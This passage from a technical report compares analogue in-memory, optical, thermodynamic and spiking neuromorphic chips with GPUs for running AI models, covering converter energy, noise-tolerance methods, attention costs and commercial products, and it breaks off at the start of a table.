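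Better converters do not remove the errors in the cells. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ROMER*, represent the result of a noisy array by a formula that, for a single output, amounts to

*y* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(1 + *ε*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ + *e*,

where *w*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ are the weights and inputs, *ε*ᵢ is the relative error of each cell and *e* is the converter's rounding error. One might hope that the cell errors average out over many rows, but the sum and its error both grow with the square root of the number of rows. Random errors of 5% in the cells leave an error of about 5% of the typical sum, however large the array.

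A more precise converter uses more energy for two reasons. The usual type finds the answer bit by bit, like someone guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range, so each extra bit takes another step. Each extra bit also halves the voltage difference that the converter has to detect. Random thermal noise must then fall by half as well, which takes about four times the energy. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) combines both effects in a formula. For a signal that fills the converter's whole voltage range, it reduces to

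*E* = *k*₁*B* + *k*₂4ᴮ,

where *B* is the number of bits, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the circuit. With 0.1 picojoules for *k*₁ and a millionth of a picojoule for *k*₂, chosen for illustration, a reading takes the following energy:

| Bits | Energy per reading (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 12 | 18 |
| 14 | 270 |

Up to about 9 bits, extra precision takes little extra energy. Beyond that, the second term dominates and each extra bit nearly quadruples the energy needed. The exact 24-bit reading would take about 280 million picojoules, far more than doing the same 256 multiplications digitally.

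In *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed published converter designs and found that their energy use can vary by orders of magnitude at the same precision and speed. Even in the best designs, the energy per reading rises above a certain speed, and that speed is lower at high precision.

Converters and the circuits around them take up space too. In the 3D NAND chip, the flash cells cover about 0.25 square millimetres, while the circuits that drive and read them cover about 5. Denser memory therefore saves less area than one might expect. *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (2026) simulated 32-kilobyte arrays and found that resistive memory needed only 40% less area per bit than SRAM.

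### Splitting numbers into slices

Designers can get more precision from a modest converter by splitting each number into slices. An 8-bit number is 16 times its upper four bits plus its lower four bits. For example, 100 is 6×16 + 4 and 75 is 4×16 + 11. Their product is

(6×4)×256 + (6×11 + 4×4)×16 + 4×11 = 6,144 + 1,312 + 44 = 7,500.

The array computes the four small products separately, the converter reads each one, and digital circuits shift the readings into place and add them. Because the slices are small numbers, each reading needs fewer bits. The number of readings, however, grows quickly:

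| Bits per slice | Readings per output | Bits for an exact sum of 256 products |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no slicing) | 1 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 64 | 9 |

Even with one-bit slices, an 8-bit converter cannot represent every result exactly, because it has 256 levels and a sum of 256 ones and zeros has 257 possible values. Designers therefore usually accept some rounding. The *SMART-AIMC* chip uses 4-bit slices with 9- and 12-bit readings, although an exact sum over its 512 rows would need 17 bits.

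Slicing the weights also takes more cells, because each slice needs its own. Le Gallo and colleagues describe the extreme case, chips that store one bit per cell. These chips are accurate, but some are limited to as few as four rows at a time, whereas chips that store a whole weight in one cell have used up to 512.

Slicing only the inputs avoids the extra cells. The 3D NAND chip feeds in each input slice by slice, and its converters keep a running count to which later slices add less. Each slice leaves a little charge that is too small to count. The chip can carry this charge over to the next slice instead of discarding it, which made the results noticeably more accurate.

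Summing more products before each reading also saves energy, but only if the network's layers are large enough. Andrulis and colleagues compared four versions of one design, from one that summed 128 products with a 6-bit converter to one that summed 8,192 with a 9-bit converter. The largest version did well on large layers but wasted energy on small ones, which could not fill its arrays. Over a whole image-recognition network, the two middle versions used the least energy.

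### How the energy compares with digital arithmetic

If an 8-bit reading takes 1 picojoule (a round number for illustration) and 256 cells share it, the converter uses about 4 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate. If the chip uses 2-bit slices, it needs 16 readings, and the converter's energy use rises to 63 femtojoules. At its theoretical peak, NVIDIA's B200 uses about 440 femtojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate, counting the power of the whole board. In this example, slicing shrinks the analogue chip's advantage from roughly 110-fold to sevenfold, before counting the energy used by the rest of the analogue chip.

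Passing current through a cell uses *G* × *V*² × *t* joules, where *t* is the length of the pulse in seconds. At 10 µS, 0.1 volts and 100 nanoseconds, this is 10 femtojoules per pass, more than the cell's share of the energy for an unsliced reading. Lower conductances reduce both this energy and the voltage lost along the wires.

The analogue advantage in the example could also shrink over time. The industry roadmap's values implied an 11-fold improvement in digital efficiency by 2037. Applied to the H100, that improvement would reduce the energy of an 8-bit multiply-accumulate to about 64 femtojoules, almost exactly the sliced analogue figure, although converters would presumably improve as well.

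Measurements show that analogue multiplication can be very efficient. *IMC-CLINIC* compares a capacitor-based SRAM chip with a digital 8-bit multiplier of the same 28 nm generation. The analogue chip uses about 16 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate (128 TOPS/W), and the digital circuit uses 390 femtojoules. This 25-fold difference is the most a user would gain, because the comparison leaves out the rest of the computer. The analogue figure was also converted from one-bit operations, not measured directly at 8 bits.

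*SMART-AIMC* includes much more of the computer, such as memory, wiring and the conversion of number formats. The layers with stored weights use a seventh of the energy they would use on a comparable digital design, in a setting that keeps LLaMA-2-7B close to its digital quality, with a perplexity of 5.6. These layers make up 92% of the operations for a 2,048-token prompt. But the remaining 8%, mainly attention, run on digital circuits and use slightly more energy than the analogue part. Including them reduces the energy saving from sevenfold to about 3.8-fold.

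These results are from simulations, and two of the paper's three authors work at EnCharge AI, which develops this type of chip. The comparison is fair in that both sides use 28 nm circuits, but a buyer would compare the chip with a current GPU such as the B200, whose peak 8-bit efficiency is about twice the digital baseline's 2.4 TOPS/W.

Chips that store weights as conductances have a further handicap. Their precision is low, so the equivalent digital arithmetic is also low-precision, which uses less energy than high-precision arithmetic. HERMES uses about 205 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, with an effective weight precision of 3 to 4 bits. A B200 at its peak uses about the same for 4-bit numbers. HERMES is built on a much older 14 nm node, so a newer version might do better, but its converters would not necessarily improve as fast as digital logic.

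### Multiplying with light

Optical processors use the same scheme with light instead of current. A modulator, which dims a laser beam in response to a voltage, sets the beam's brightness to represent an input. A second modulator dims the beam again to represent the weight. If the first lets through half of the light and the second lets through 80% of what remains, 40% comes out, which is the product of 0.5 and 0.8. A photodetector then turns the light into current. When several beams of different colours reach the same detector, the current is proportional to their total brightness, so the detector adds the products.

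Brightness, like conductance, cannot be negative. Some designs solve this with interference, in which overlapping light waves reinforce or cancel each other. A beam splitter can combine two waves with amplitudes *a* and *b* so that one detector receives their sum and another their difference. Detectors measure power, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so subtracting one reading from the other gives

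(*a* + *b*)²/2 − (*a* − *b*)²/2 = 2*ab*.

Delaying one of the waves by half a wavelength reverses its sign, and with it the sign of the product.

Other designs build a whole matrix from interferometers. Each interferometer splits the incoming light into two paths, delays one and recombines them. The delay determines how much light leaves through each exit. Two meshes of these devices with a row of modulators between them can represent any matrix, up to an overall scale. A 64 × 64 matrix takes 2,016 interferometers in each mesh and 64 modulators, or 4,096 devices in all, one per weight.

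Light crosses a one-centimetre chip in roughly a tenth of a nanosecond, without having to charge a wire. But the inputs and outputs are still digital, so every input needs a digital-to-analogue converter (DAC) and a modulator, and every output needs a detector and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC). These converters must handle billions of numbers per second to take advantage of light's speed, and each conversion takes more energy at that rate. As in an electrical array, the energy per multiplication falls only if many weights share each conversion.

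The laser draws power as well, and some of its light never reaches a detector. If a beam passes through 64 devices and each absorbs 2%, only 27% of the light gets through. More precise readings also need more light, because photons arrive at random and a detector that receives *n* of them on average has an uncertainty of about √*n*. Telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes around 65,000 photons, or 8 femtojoules of infrared light, and each further bit quadruples that amount, as it does in an electronic converter at high precision. At 8 bits, the light uses little energy per weight when many weights share it. A 12-bit reading takes about 2 picojoules, not counting losses in the laser and along the light's path.

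The largest obstacle to running language models on optical processors is memory. There is no compact, practical way to store billions of weights as light, so these processors usually keep them in electronic memory and use voltages or small heaters to set the optical devices. The optical devices are also large. If an interferometer measures 100 by 20 micrometres, at most 500 fit on a square millimetre, compared with at least 28,000 weights in the phase-change chips. An optical processor must therefore load a large model piece by piece, so it needs the same memory reads as a GPU and would gain little in single-user decode.

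## What analogue chips have achieved

Researchers have run neural networks with tens of millions of weights on analogue chips with little loss of accuracy. For language models with billions of weights, the published results come from simulations, usually with noise levels taken from real devices.

### Networks that ran on real chips

The table lists five analogue chips that Narayanan and colleagues compare, including their own 3D NAND design. The energy figures cover only the arrays, meaning the memory cells and the circuits that drive and read them.

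| Chip | Weights on the chip | Task | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | TOPS/W of the arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chip, phase-change (2023) | 8.9 million | Transcribing speech | 0.9 | 20 |
| IBM HERMES, phase-change (2023) | 4.2 million | Sorting images into 10 classes | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| Resistive memory (2025) | 66,000 | Recognising handwritten digits | 1.6 | 20.7 |
| Mythic, flash (2022) | 80 million | Detecting body poses | Not given | 5.2 |
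| IBM and Micron, 3D NAND (2026) | 25 million | Sorting images into 10 or 100 classes | 0.4 or 3.2 | 4.2 |

A B200 reaches about 10 TOPS/W at its 4-bit peak, counting the whole board's power. Only two of the five chips clearly beat it. Both use much older transistors (14 nm and 65 nm), which leaves some hope for analogue designs, but the arrays are the most efficient part of any analogue computer.

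The test of the 3D NAND chip shows how much such figures can leave out. Narayanan and colleagues wrote an image-recognition network with 11 million weights into the flash cells. The chip did the multiplications, and ordinary software did everything else. To measure power, they ran a few multiplications in an endless loop. The accuracy was therefore measured on a complete network, but nobody has measured the energy the complete task would take.

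IBM has also run ALBERT, a small language model that reads text but does not write it, on phase-change hardware. ALBERT reuses the same weights in all 12 of its layers, so it needs only about 7 million. Llama 3 70B has about 10,000 times as many. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a set of language tasks averaged 1.8% below the digital version's.

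### Whether a large model would fit

Narayanan and colleagues report a density of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre for the 3D NAND chip, but they count a million as 1,048,576, so the true density is about 5.03 million. Some current models have about a trillion weights. At that density, they would need about 199,000 square millimetres, or about 250 dies of 800 square millimetres each, which is close to the largest size a factory can print.

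The next table applies the same calculation to older analogue chips and compares them with digital memory holding 4-bit weights. The analogue rows assume dies of 800 square millimetres, and the digital rows use the capacity of actual products.

| Hardware | Needed for a trillion weights |
|---|---|
| Phase-change, at the density of HERMES | 44,000 dies |
| Phase-change, at the density of IBM's speech chip | 18,000 dies |
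| Flash, at the density of Mythic's chip | 3,000 dies |
| 3D NAND | 250 dies |
| Groq 3 (digital, SRAM) | 1,000 chips |
| NVIDIA Rubin (digital, high-bandwidth memory) | 2 GPUs |

The 3D NAND design makes a very large model conceivable on analogue hardware for the first time. It needs fewer chips than Groq's digital design, which NVIDIA already sells. It still needs far more chips than a GPU system, with 250 analogue dies against two Rubin GPUs, although those GPUs carry nearly 200 memory dies between them. Each analogue die is also two dies, because IBM and Micron bond a logic die onto a memory die.

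The density could rise a lot, because the flash cells take up only about a twentieth of the area that the circuits need. If the circuits shrank to the size of the cells, 13 dies would hold a trillion weights. Narayanan and colleagues expect to save space by removing calibration circuits and operating modes that they needed only for testing, but shrinking the circuits 20-fold would also require much smaller converters.

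### Training a model to tolerate noise

Noise can make a language model useless if the model has not been adapted for it. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. One day after the weights were written, the model averaged 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 74.4% on digital hardware and about 25% for guessing.

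The usual remedy is noise-aware training. At each step, the developer adds random errors like the chip's to a copy of the weights, and rounds inputs and outputs as the converters would. The network computes its answer with the distorted copy, and the developer adjusts the original weights to reduce the mistakes. Because the errors differ at every step, only weights that can change slightly without affecting the answer much do well.

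*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and Llama 3.2 1B. Each original model generated text, and the noisy copy learned to reproduce the original's predictions. Karfakis and Gupta report that, with simulated chip noise, this training raised Phi-3-mini's average score on a set of tests from 72.9% to 79.7%. Llama 3.2 1B's average rose from 36.4% to 45.5%.

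The training used billions of tokens, far fewer than it takes to train a model from scratch. But a developer would have to repeat it for every new model, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

### Running a model without retraining

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the chip represents each layer. With exact arithmetic, the rewritten layer would give the same result as the original. On a noisy chip it gives a better one. There are three changes:

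1. **Subtract the average input.** Part of a layer's input is the same for every token. A computer can multiply this part by the weights in advance and add the result digitally, so the analogue array has to process only what varies. In Qwen3-1.7B, the constant part makes up between a quarter and a third of the input, measured by its squared size.
2. **Mix the outputs.** A few large outputs force the converter to cover a wide range, which leaves few levels for the others. The chip therefore computes mixtures of the outputs, and digital circuits unmix them after the reading.
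3. **Mix the inputs.** The largest weight in an array determines the scale for all of them, so one very large weight pushes the rest down towards the noise. Mixing the inputs spreads large weights over many cells.

Four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 illustrate the second change. A suitable mixture makes each new value by adding three of the outputs, subtracting the fourth and halving the result, with a different output subtracted each time. This gives 4, 4, 4 and −4, so the largest value is half as big. The choice of mixture matters because analogue arrays often make the same error on every output. If all four outputs are too high by 2, this mixture leaves an error of 2 on each, whereas the most common mixture of this type would combine the errors into a single error of 4.

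Karfakis and Gupta also restrict mixing to inputs that go to the same array. A large layer occupies many arrays, each with its own converters, so mixing inputs across arrays would spread a large value into all of them. For some layers, this made the converter error up to 12 times larger.

In the simulation, the three changes raised Phi-4's score from 27.0% to 72.2%, about two points below the digital result, and added less than 1% to the number of operations. Smaller models recovered less. In the comparison with noise-aware training, Phi-3-mini reached 78.4% and Llama 3.2 1B reached 42.8%, so retraining still worked slightly better.

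These results look inconsistent with those in *IMC-CLINIC*, where Chen and colleagues simulated arrays with 9-bit converters. Even with the best clipping, four language models scored 4.7 to 13.3 percentage points below their digital versions. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams set the converters' range differently. Chen and colleagues made it wide enough for the largest result that could occur, while Karfakis and Gupta fitted it to the results that each array actually produces. A narrower range gives finer steps, but Chen and colleagues warn that analogue noise then covers a larger part of each step. Karfakis and Gupta count only the bits that remain after converter noise, so a real chip would need converters with more than 6 nominal bits to match their simulation.

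### Why attention fits badly

Both methods compute attention with digital circuits. A layer's weights can stay in the same cells for months, but for attention an analogue chip would have to write a new key-value entry for every token. Each write would introduce new errors, and there would be no time for careful calibration.

Constant writing also wears out the cells. Suppose an array has room for 8,192 tokens and the chip reuses it for one conversation after another. At 100 tokens per second, it rewrites each row every 82 seconds. Flash cells that last 10,000 rewrites would fail after nine or ten days, and resistive cells that last a million would fail after about two and a half years. Phase-change cells would outlast the computer. But during prefill the chip can write 10,000 tokens per second to the cache, and at that rate the resistive cells would last only nine or ten days.

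In *Selective KV Cache Protection*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make analogue attention work. They fitted a noise model to measurements of hundreds of chips and applied it to nine language models in simulation. With the whole KV cache in analogue memory, average perplexity rose from 11.06 to 33.91.

The damage depended on where in the text the errors occurred. Language models direct a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is, because attention shares must add up to one and any surplus has to go somewhere. An error there affects every later token. The most recent tokens also matter more than most because they provide the immediate context.

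The proposed chip therefore keeps the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory. When a token becomes too old for this window, its entry moves to a digital waiting area. Once enough entries collect there, the chip writes them into the analogue array as one batch, checks them and deletes the digital copies. It computes attention over all tokens together. Perplexity fell to 11.95, close to the digital result.

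Feng and colleagues also considered a hybrid version that uses analogue circuits only for prefill and runs decode digitally. By their design estimates, the fully analogue version with protection uses only about 11% less energy in decode than the hybrid. In a simulation of a chip at 100 °C, the fully analogue version also solved fewer school mathematics problems, 80.2% compared with 84.8%. Most of the benefit of analogue computing for attention therefore seems to disappear even with a good solution to the noise problem.

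### Correcting the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models suit analogue chips better in one respect, because the weights of idle experts can stay in place without using energy. But noise distorts the choices of the router, the small part of the network that decides which experts handle each token. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a few experts ended up with most of the work while others were hardly used.

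Their remedy, ROMER, has two steps. First, the developer runs sample text through the model to see which experts it uses most, and overwrites the least used ones with copies of the most used. The chip then averages the outputs of the two copies, so their random errors partly cancel and the variance of the noise halves. The second step adjusts the scores the router uses to rank the experts. Noise spreads these scores too far apart and makes the router overconfident, so ROMER raises the lower half of the scores and lowers the upper half by a fixed share of their spread.

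Zhou and colleagues report that ROMER reduces perplexity by up to 59.8%. This figure comes from a simulation at 85 °C in which the unprotected models had almost stopped working. In another test, ROMER reduced perplexity by 1 to 6% at 25 °C and by 5 to 13% at 80 °C. The method also deletes some of the model's experts. Replacing four to six usually helped, but replacing 16 made one model much worse at 25 °C than it was with no protection.

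### Why prefill and decode gain differently

An analogue chip can save energy on arithmetic, reading weights, or both. Analogue chips that use SRAM save mainly on arithmetic, because they have to keep reloading a large model's weights. Chips with denser memory, such as 3D NAND, could hold all the weights and avoid reloading them.

The following table gives estimated gains for Llama 3 70B with 4-bit weights, 8-bit arithmetic and 4,000 tokens of context. The digital figures combine the H100's energy for reading memory with the B200's peak efficiency. The SRAM chip is assumed, for illustration, to use a tenth of the digital chip's energy for arithmetic. The 3D NAND chip has a measured efficiency of 4.2 TOPS/W and doesn't need to read weights from memory. Both analogue chips read the key-value cache as a digital chip does. The estimates leave out standby power and the attention calculation.

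| Task | Digital energy per token (J) | Share used for arithmetic | Gain with SRAM chip | Gain with 3D NAND chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 3.4 | 0.9% | 1.01× | 22× |
| Decode, 256 users | 0.16 | 19% | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Prefill, 1,000 tokens | 0.034 | 90% | 5.4× | 1.0× |

The SRAM column follows from Amdahl's law, where *f* is the share used for arithmetic and *A* is 10. In prefill, *f* is 0.90 and the gain is 1 / (0.10 + 0.09), or a little over 5. In decode for one user, *f* is so small that even eliminating the arithmetic would make no visible difference.

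The 3D NAND chip, by contrast, does very well with a single user, because a digital chip then spends most of its energy reading weights. In prefill and large batches, there is little of that energy to save, and the arrays' arithmetic is no more efficient than the B200's. The 22-fold gain would also take about 18 full-size dies serving one person at a time, which few customers would pay for. A slow, cheap version for a home or office computer seems more plausible than one for a data centre.

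Other studies give more optimistic estimates. Karfakis and Gupta cite simulations in which IBM designs achieve 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100 for models that fit on the chip. But the A100 dates from 2020, and digital chips have since become several times more efficient.

Chen and colleagues argue that prefill and similar work are becoming more important. AI agents read long documents and histories, operators combine more users in each batch, and some systems guess several tokens ahead and check them in one pass. These trends increase the share of arithmetic, which makes SRAM chips more beneficial. But longer histories also require larger caches, which still need ordinary memory.

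### Products

EnCharge AI, which grew out of Naveen Verma's laboratory at Princeton University, makes the most advanced analogue chip aimed at language models. The chip, called the EN100, computes with SRAM and capacitors. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it performs 200 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS/W, on a card small enough for a laptop. EnCharge announced the chip in May 2025 but had published no benchmarks, price or sales figures by November 2026.

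The company has not stated the number format either, and the comparison with digital chips depends on it. If the EN100 uses 8-bit numbers, it is about five times as efficient as a B200 at its peak and about three times as efficient as NVIDIA's newer Rubin. If it uses 4-bit numbers, the advantage over the B200 falls to 2.4 times. The digital Hailo-10H is a more obvious rival for a laptop card than a B200. Its Israeli maker, Hailo, advertises 40 trillion 4-bit operations per second at a typical 2.5 watts, which is 16 TOPS/W.

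Verma cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication alone on chips of this type. If the EN100's arrays reach that figure, they use 16% of the chip's energy, and the rest goes to memory, control and moving data. In that case, even if the arrays used no energy, the whole chip's efficiency would rise from 24 TOPS/W to only about 29.

Memory is a tighter limit. The EN100 can read 68 gigabytes per second from memory, or about 8 per watt. The B200 reads about the same amount per watt, so the analogue chip has no advantage for work limited by memory speed. Peddie calculates that a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights could produce at most about 10 tokens per second, or one every 0.1 seconds. If the 200 trillion operations are 8-bit, the chip could process a 1,000-token prompt, about two pages of text, in 0.07 seconds.

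The American company Mythic keeps the weights in flash cells, so it avoids this limit for models that fit. Its 2022 chip holds 80 million weights, and a model with 7 billion would need almost 90 of them. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, said in an interview (Harold, 2026, *Mythic and Videantis*) that the company's analogue circuits handle only matrix multiplication, which he put at 95% of the problem. Mythic has partnered with the chip designer Videantis for the remaining 5%.

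The interview also mentions the potential for 100 times the efficiency of GPUs. If matrix multiplication accounts for 95% of a GPU's energy use, eliminating that part would give a 20-fold gain. To reach 100, the remaining 5%, which is digital, would have to become at least five times as efficient. That is possible for a chip with a narrower purpose than a GPU, but the fivefold gain would come from digital design.

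China's Anatrix has built an analogue chip, the AX100, for a different calculation. A neural network layer multiplies a known input by a matrix, whereas the AX100 takes the matrix and the result and finds the input. It represents the equation as a circuit with feedback, and the voltages give the answer once they settle. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that the chip solved an equation in less than 100 nanoseconds, but gives no matrix size, precision or power.

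In the company's own experiments, the method cut the cost of updating the weights of two AI models by 92% and 56%. Such equations also come up in robot control and mobile networks. Running a trained language model involves almost none of them, so the AX100 does not compete with the GPUs that run chatbots.

### The chip "478 times faster" than an A100

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that a Chinese chip was far faster than an NVIDIA GPU, one of them under the headline *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026). The claim comes from *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), a paper in *Science* by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

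The chip reconstructs the folded surface of a patient's brain from a scan. It starts with a simple closed surface and moves it into place in many small steps. At each step, a small neural network calculates the direction of movement, and a solver estimates the error. If the error is too large, a digital computer has to repeat the step at a smaller size. The new chip stores the step size as the conductance of a phase-change cell and lets it drift to a suitable value. In other uses, this drift corrupts stored weights.

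*Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) gives the times for the complete task. Depending on how much error the solver allowed, an A100 took between 1.8 and 21 seconds, and the chip took between 3.8 and 426 milliseconds. The 478-fold gain therefore applies to the loosest setting, and the chip was about 50 times as fast at the strictest. The chip's times combine measurements with simulations.

The neural network's largest matrix has 128 × 128 weights, while Llama 3 70B has about four million times as many in total. A GPU is fast because it does many multiplications at once, so a small network that must finish one step before starting the next probably leaves most of an A100 idle. Specialised digital chips are a fairer comparison, and Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the new chip was 3.8 to 36 times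 as fast as those and used 12 to 25 times less power. This is impressive for a 40 nm chip, but it doesn't show how fast analogue hardware could run a chatbot.

### Optical and thermodynamic chips

The largest optical test on standard AI models came from the American company Lightmatter. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), published in *Nature*, describes a processor that multiplies with light. It ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of digital hardware and without retraining. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 TOPS/W. It used a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale. At 16 bits, an H100 reaches 1.4 TOPS/W and a B200 about 2.3, so the optical processor was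 less efficient than both GPUs. Lightmatter's commercial products use light only to connect chips.

Microsoft's *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (2025), also in *Nature*, describes a machine that avoids most of the energy-intensive conversions between analogue and digital signals in optical computing. Light from tiny LEDs passes through a modulator that holds the weights, and sensors turn the sum into a voltage. Analogue electronics then feed that voltage back to the LEDs. The signal goes round until it stops changing, and a converter reads only the final answer. The machine holds 256 weights at a time and handled up to 4,096 by splitting the work. It classified small images of digits and clothes. Microsoft projects that a much larger version could reach 500 TOPS/W with 8-bit weights, about 110 times the B200's peak, but it has not built one. The method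 also needs networks designed to settle into a stable answer, and today's language models do not work that way.

In December 2025 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported LightGen, an optical chip that generates images. It has more than two million optical neurons, and the team measured its speed and energy efficiency at more than 100 times those of an A100. Like the brain-surface chip, LightGen was designed for a narrow task, so these results are weak evidence of how such chips would perform on other kinds of AI.

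Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise as a source of randomness instead of suppressing it. Some AI methods need random samples from a complicated probability distribution, and a digital computer has to calculate every random number. In one design, each circuit flips at random between 0 and 1, a voltage makes one value more likely, and connections to other circuits make certain combinations more common. Once the chip has settled, reading the circuits gives a sample. In 2025 the American start-up Extropic estimated, from simulations of a chip much larger than its prototype, that such hardware could generate simple images of clothes with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU would use. Another start-up, Normal Computing, connected eight analogue circuits and used their noise to draw samples and invert small matrices. A language model also draws a random sample when it chooses each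 token, but this takes a tiny part of its energy, so thermodynamic chips would be of little use without different AI models.

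## How spiking neuromorphic chips work and what they have achieved

Analogue chips are designed to use less energy for each multiplication, while spiking neuromorphic chips replace multiplications with additions and skip as many additions as possible. Whether this saves energy depends on how often the neurons send signals and how much energy it takes to deliver them.

The field goes back to Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, who argued in the 1980s that electronic circuits could imitate nerve cells directly. Transistors and capacitors naturally do some of what a neuron does, such as building up a signal and letting it fade. For example, Katti and colleagues say that a filter that smooths a signal takes two basic components in analogue form, while a digital version takes dozens of logic blocks.

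The brain is a tempting model because it runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of a B200's power limit. According to Katti and colleagues, its grey matter uses about 3 watts, with more than half going to communication and only about 0.05 watts to computation. A chip that imitates the brain therefore has to save energy on moving signals as well as on arithmetic.

The word "neuromorphic" now covers digital chips as well as analogue ones like BrainScaleS-2, which are close to Mead's idea. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 (from Dresden and Manchester) are digital but built for networks that communicate by spikes. IBM's NorthPole is also digital but does not use spikes. Only its layout, with memory next to every processing unit, is based on the brain. Modha (2025), in *PNAS*, describes the IBM team as "driven not so much by neuroscience".

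### One spiking neuron

A unit in an ordinary network adds up its weighted inputs once and passes on a number. A spiking neuron keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, and sends a spike when the total reaches a threshold. In the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, part of the total leaks away at every time step:

*V*(*t*) = *λ* × *V*(*t* − 1) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ(*t*)

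*V*(*t*) is the neuron's potential at step *t*, *λ* is the fraction of the potential that remains from the previous step, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of input *i*. *s*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if that input sends a spike at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't. When *V* reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its potential falls by the threshold amount.

In a simple example, a neuron has a threshold of 10 and keeps half of its potential at each step. Input A has a weight of 8 and input B a weight of 6.

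| Step | Incoming spike | Left from the previous step | Potential | Output | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 8 | – | 8 |
| 2 | None | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 8 | – | 8 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 12 | Spike | 2 |
| 5 | None | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |

The timing of the inputs matters. If A and B had both sent a spike in step 1, the potential would have reached 14 and the neuron would have fired immediately.

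Since *s*ᵢ is always 0 or 1, the neuron adds an input's weight when a spike arrives and does nothing for silent inputs, so it never has to multiply inputs by weights. It can encode a number in how many spikes it sends within a fixed number of steps (rate coding) or in how soon it sends the first one.

### Cores, memory and routing

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a network runs on hardware. The chip has 152 small cores, each with a simple processor and 128 kilobytes of memory for its neurons and their weights. A timer wakes the cores at every time step, typically once a millisecond. Each core goes through the spikes that arrived during the previous step, looks up which of its neurons they affect, and adds the corresponding weights. It then updates its neurons and goes back to sleep.

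When a neuron fires, its core sends a packet containing the neuron's identification number. A router in the middle of the chip looks up this number in a table and copies the packet to every core or neighbouring chip that needs it. The packet is 40 bits long, although the spike carries only one bit of information.

Loihi 2 has a similar structure, but uses dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses (the weighted connections between neurons) where SpiNNaker2 uses software. These circuits and a newer manufacturing process let it fit about a million neurons on a chip, compared with SpiNNaker2's 150,000, but it supports fewer kinds of algorithm.

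Chips like these save energy only if they use little power while waiting. SpiNNaker2 draws about 0.24 watts with all its cores asleep. Scholze and colleagues tested it on recognising hand gestures in recordings from a camera that reports only changes in brightness. Running every core at high speed used 1.02 joules per second of recording. Switching a core to high speed only when many spikes arrived cut this to 0.74 joules. Keeping every core at low speed used 2.01 joules, because the chip needed three times as long and drew power throughout.

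### When spikes save energy

Suppose a network uses rate coding over *T* time steps, and its neurons fire in a fraction *s* of them. Each connection then carries *n* = *T* × *s* spikes on average. An ordinary connection takes one multiply-accumulate, with energy *E*mac, and the spiking one takes *n* additions, with energy *E*add each. Spiking therefore uses less energy for arithmetic if

*n* < *E*mac / *E*add.

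*Attacking the Spike* (2022) assigns 4.6 picojoules to each 32-bit multiply-accumulate in a conventional network and 0.9 to each addition in a spiking one, so the spiking network uses less energy if it has fewer than about 5 spikes per connection. Most spiking networks stay well below that. By this calculation, the spiking versions of several image-recognition networks use between 1.8 and 12.6 times less energy than the conventional versions.

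But comparing against 32-bit arithmetic favours spiking networks, because ordinary networks can also use much narrower numbers. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares each spiking network with an ordinary network that can express the same range of values. A neuron that can fire up to five times has six possible outputs, from zero to five spikes, so its ordinary equivalent needs just 3 bits. Multiplying by a 3-bit number takes roughly three additions, which lowers the break-even point to about 3 spikes.

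The twin can also skip inputs that are zero. If 80% of inputs are zero, as Yan and colleagues assume, it does only a fifth of the multiplications, and the break-even point falls to about 0.6 spikes.

Sending spikes between cores also takes energy. Yan and colleagues estimate, from measurements of Intel's first Loihi chip, that sending a spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules. An ordinary network can send its numbers in a regular stream without attaching an address to each one, which takes about 0.25 picojoules per bit. A 3-bit number therefore takes 0.75 picojoules, a quarter of the energy of a spike. Each spike also makes the chip read a weight from memory, so a neuron that fires twice causes two reads, compared with one for an ordinary neuron.

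| Costs included, for five time steps | Break-even spikes per connection |
|---|---|
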